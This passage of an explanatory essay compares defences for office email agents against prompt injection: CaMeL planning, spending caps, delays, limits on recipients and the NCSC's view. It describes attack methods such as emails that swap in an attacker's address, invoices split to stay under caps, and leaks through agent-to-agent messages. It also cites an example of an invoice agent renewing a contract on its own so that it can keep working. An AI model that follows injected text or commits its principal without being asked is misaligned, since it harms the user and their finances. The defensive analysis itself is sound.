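2. A second model reads the email and returns the address. This model has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks a rule. For example, it may send mail to known addresses but must ask the user about unknown ones.

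If the email also contains an order to forward the user's tax documents, nothing happens, because the program has no step for forwarding documents. The attacker can still write "Bob's new address is" followed by the attacker's own address. The program will then carry out the user's request with the wrong address, and only the rule in the last step can stop it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the labels that make such rules possible. Each piece of data has a label that records its sources and who may read it, and the software uses these labels to allow or deny each action.

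Much business fraud works by changing a detail like Bob's address. In the earlier example of a supplier whose bank details had supposedly changed, the user did want to pay the supplier, so fixing the plan in advance would not stop the fraud. The agent would also need a rule about which accounts it may pay.

Evidence is mixed on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that CAISI also used, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a larger drop in systems where one agent assigns work to several others. They tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the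 two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it had seen any data. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a customer's email, and the customer wants a delivery date from the warehouse system. An ordinary agent reads the email and looks up the date. Under CaMeL, the agent can look it up only if the model that wrote the program included that step without having seen the email.

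Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the security of several agents on a version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for 94% of the successes without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so CaMeL couldn't improve its security on this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune to stronger, adaptive attacks.

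The remaining 0.2% came from agents that passed text to one another. One agent included a stranger's words in a message to another, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send instructions and outside data separately. After that, no attack succeeded, but the fix lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

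CaMeL also needs somebody to write and update its rules, a burden that Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about security policies. An agent that handles all mail as it arrives would be particularly hard to set up, because its plan would have to cover every kind of request in advance. The more steps the plan allows, the more an attacker can try to trigger.

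### Caps and permitted recipients

Limits on amounts and recipients are easier to understand, and banks and employers have long used them for people. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends putting them as close as possible to the effect they limit. The payment system should enforce the maximum payment, because deceiving the agent doesn't change a limit set there. A deceived agent could ignore a limit that is only written in its instructions.

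The guide suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can do before somebody or something else has to decide. A limit on each payment doesn't cap the total. If an agent can pay up to £500 at a time, an attacker can send 20 invoices for £450 and collect £9,000. A weekly limit of £1,000 on payments to accounts the company has never paid before would keep the loss from those invoices to £1,000 a week.

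Some harmful actions stay within every numerical limit. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the agent can continue its work. The vendor and amount may be permitted, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. The example involves no attacker, but one could easily send an email suggesting such a renewal. OpenAI would let the agent pay routine invoices and require a separate decision for any new commitment.

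Caps cause little delay when most legitimate actions are small and go to familiar recipients. They cause more in a company that often takes on new suppliers, whose first invoices must wait for a person to approve them. Operators can reduce the delay by raising the limits, but every increase raises the maximum loss by the same amount.

### Delays and undo

A delay before an action takes effect gives people and software time to find out that a message was malicious. This can restore some of the protection lost when agents read mail the moment it arrives. But a delay is useful only if a person or program is likely to discover the attack before the delay ends.

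Anti-phishing services took nearly nine hours on average to detect the attacks that Oest and colleagues studied. A five-minute hold on an agent's actions would have ended long before then, but a 24-hour hold would usually have lasted long enough. If the mail provider then removed the malicious email, the agent's software could cancel every waiting action that the email had prompted. The software would need a record of which email prompted each action, and CaMeL already tracks where data come from.

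If the email went to only one finance officer, no colleague can report it, so the company would do better to use the delay to call the supplier.

How much a delay matters depends on the action. An invoice due in 30 days can wait a day with almost no harm, but a message telling a client that the user is running ten minutes late is useless the next morning. Sending mail to familiar contacts at once and holding only mail to new addresses would avoid most of the inconvenience.

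An action can be undone only where the agent's side controls the result. The user can take a label off an email or restore a deleted file if the system keeps a copy. A bank may be able to recall a transfer, and a card company can sometimes reverse a payment. Nobody can make an attacker forget a document, so any delay meant to prevent a disclosure has to come before the agent sends anything.

### Five actions by one inbox agent

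Suppose a small firm has an agent that reads all incoming mail and can take five kinds of action. The table shows the likely harm from each if an email deceives the agent:

| Action | Likely harm | Can the firm limit the loss beforehand? | Can it reverse the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label mail | A genuine warning goes unread | Yes, if the agent can't delete or hide mail | Yes |
| Draft a reply | The user sends a misleading message | Yes, if the draft can't load anything from outside | Yes, until the user sends it |
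| Send to a new address | A scam goes out in the firm's name | Partly, by limiting the number and contents of messages | No |
| Pay an invoice | A thief receives the money | Yes, with caps and a list of accounts | Sometimes |
| Disclose a document | An attacker learns a secret | Only by restricting which documents the agent can open or send | No |

**Labelling mail.** A wrong label is easy to correct, but it may do harm before anyone finds it. An attacker who has stolen a password could trick the agent into filing the bank's fraud alert under "Newsletters", and the user might not see it for a week. The firm can require alerts from its bank to stay in the inbox whatever their label. With that rule in place, the agent can label mail freely, and an operator could tolerate quite a high error rate.

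**Drafting a reply.** A draft isn't sent until a person sends it. The software should show it as plain text, because a preview that loads images could leak data before the user decides whether to send it, much as the messages from Copilot Cowork did. Drafting protects busy users less than careful ones, because someone who sends drafts without reading them has in effect let the agent send mail.

**Sending to a new address.** The firm can't recall a message once it has arrived, but it can prohibit attachments and limit the number of people a deceived agent can reach to, say, five new recipients a day. If the same email deceived 10,000 such agents, they could still send 50,000 scam messages a day from genuine accounts. A provider that hosts all of these agents could watch for a surge of similar messages and hold them.

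The contents of a message also matter, because an agent that has just read confidential mail can disclose it in an ordinary sentence, with no attachment. The firm can prevent this by letting the agent send new contacts only fixed texts, such as opening hours or an acknowledgement, and leaving other replies to them as drafts. That removes much of the convenience, though new contacts may be a small part of the firm's mail.

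**Paying an invoice.** The payment system can require that an invoice match an order the firm has placed and that the money go to a verified account. The £8,200 payment from the earlier example would then fail because the account number had changed, even though the supplier's name and the amount were right. A genuine change of account would have to wait until someone had phoned the supplier, but this is a small inconvenience because suppliers seldom change banks.

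Under these rules, the agent can still pay too early, or pay a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived. But the firm can recover from such errors far more easily than from a payment to a thief. OpenAI's comparison with capped refunds fits payment better than the other powerful actions in the table.

**Disclosing a document.** A cap of one document a day would do little to protect the firm if that document was its customer list. The loss depends on what the document contains and who receives it, and the firm may never learn either. OpenAI points out that if an agent summarises customer records, requiring approval before it sends a message doesn't prevent disclosure by another permitted route. The firm therefore needs to restrict what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

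The agent can send a brochure to anyone. It could send a contract only to the other party, at an address the firm entered when it signed the contract, and only after a delay long enough for somebody to object. It should have no access to payroll files while handling strangers' mail. If the firm can't separate its files this way, it shouldn't let the agent send documents.

### Whether useful agents can keep their powers

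OpenAI wants systems that keep the effect of a deception small "even if some attacks succeed". On this view, a company can accept some successful attacks on its agents because each has only a small effect, just as a shop can accept some undeserved refunds.

Willison says that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that get through. In September 2025 The Economist suggested that AI engineers learn from the Victorians, who made their structures stronger than necessary because their iron was unreliable. Willison mostly agreed for software built on language models in general, but rejected the idea for security. Flaws in iron occur by chance, but an attacker searches for weak points and can test emails on a private copy of the agent until one works.

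This objection is strong against relying on a detector, but much weaker against relying on a cap. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent saves a firm £2,000 of work a month, and that the firm limits its possible losses to £1,000 a month. The firm still gains if an attacker takes the full £1,000 every month, so it doesn't need to know the agent's failure rate. If the agent can send out the customer list, the possible loss has no such limit, and an attack success rate of 1% is far too high when the attacker can keep trying.

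Willison also recommends limiting losses by giving programming agents that can see cloud service passwords only accounts with strict spending limits and no access to the live product. So Willison and OpenAI agree about limits that ordinary software enforces, but they disagree about how much an agent should be able to do when the remaining protection depends on the model's own judgement.

Britain's NCSC is more pessimistic about the technology. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C compares prompt injection to an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Developers can stop that attack because databases can keep commands separate from data. Language models don't distinguish between the two, so prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix. David C calls a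 language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises organisations to plan for a risk that remains after all their precautions.

Designers should assume that an attacker who deceives the agent can use all of its tools directly, and choose its tools on that basis. If the system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job. David C also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from a party, it should have only that party's privileges.

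Taken literally, this rule would prevent an agent from doing most office work. A stranger can't file the firm's mail or pay its bills, so an agent reading a stranger's email couldn't either. The rule becomes practical when the authority for an action comes from something other than the email. For example, an agent can learn from a supplier's email that an invoice has arrived, but rely on the firm's own order and its verified record of the account as authority to pay. The agent still saves somebody the work, without giving the supplier any power over the firm's money.

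Whether an agent can keep its powers therefore depends on how precisely someone can describe its job in advance. Paying invoices that match orders is easy to describe, but nobody can write comparable rules for "read my mail and do whatever needs doing", because the user wants the agent to decide what a stranger's message calls for. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper in which 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft propose designs that deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks, in exchange for security.

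The maintenance tests give some reason to expect CaMeL to cause fewer lost tasks as models improve, since stronger models lost fewer under it than weaker ones did. But even the two strongest lost 13.4 points on average, which many companies would notice.

OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose between the normal settings and Lockdown Mode, which limits what ChatGPT can do. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, has said the mode is meant for people at higher risk because of who they are or what they work on, not for everyone. In published answers to users, OpenAI says prompt injection "is not currently a major risk" but could become more serious, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. Willison (2026) welcomed the mode because its limits don't depend on an AI's judgement, but took its existence to imply that ChatGPT's normal settings don't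 give robust protection against a determined thief.

That inference seems right, though it doesn't show that the normal settings are a mistake. Most users are unlikely to attract an attacker willing to spend days on them, and stricter settings would deny them live browsing every day. But an email that works on one user's agent may work on many others, so an ordinary user's risk depends partly on how attractive other users are to attackers.

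Anthropic is trying to let agents keep their powers by improving the judgement that controls how those powers are used. In a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in Claude Code's auto mode. Even if those attempts were independent and typical, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise a malicious program whose installation looks like a normal step in the user's project. He responded to the results by putting more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.
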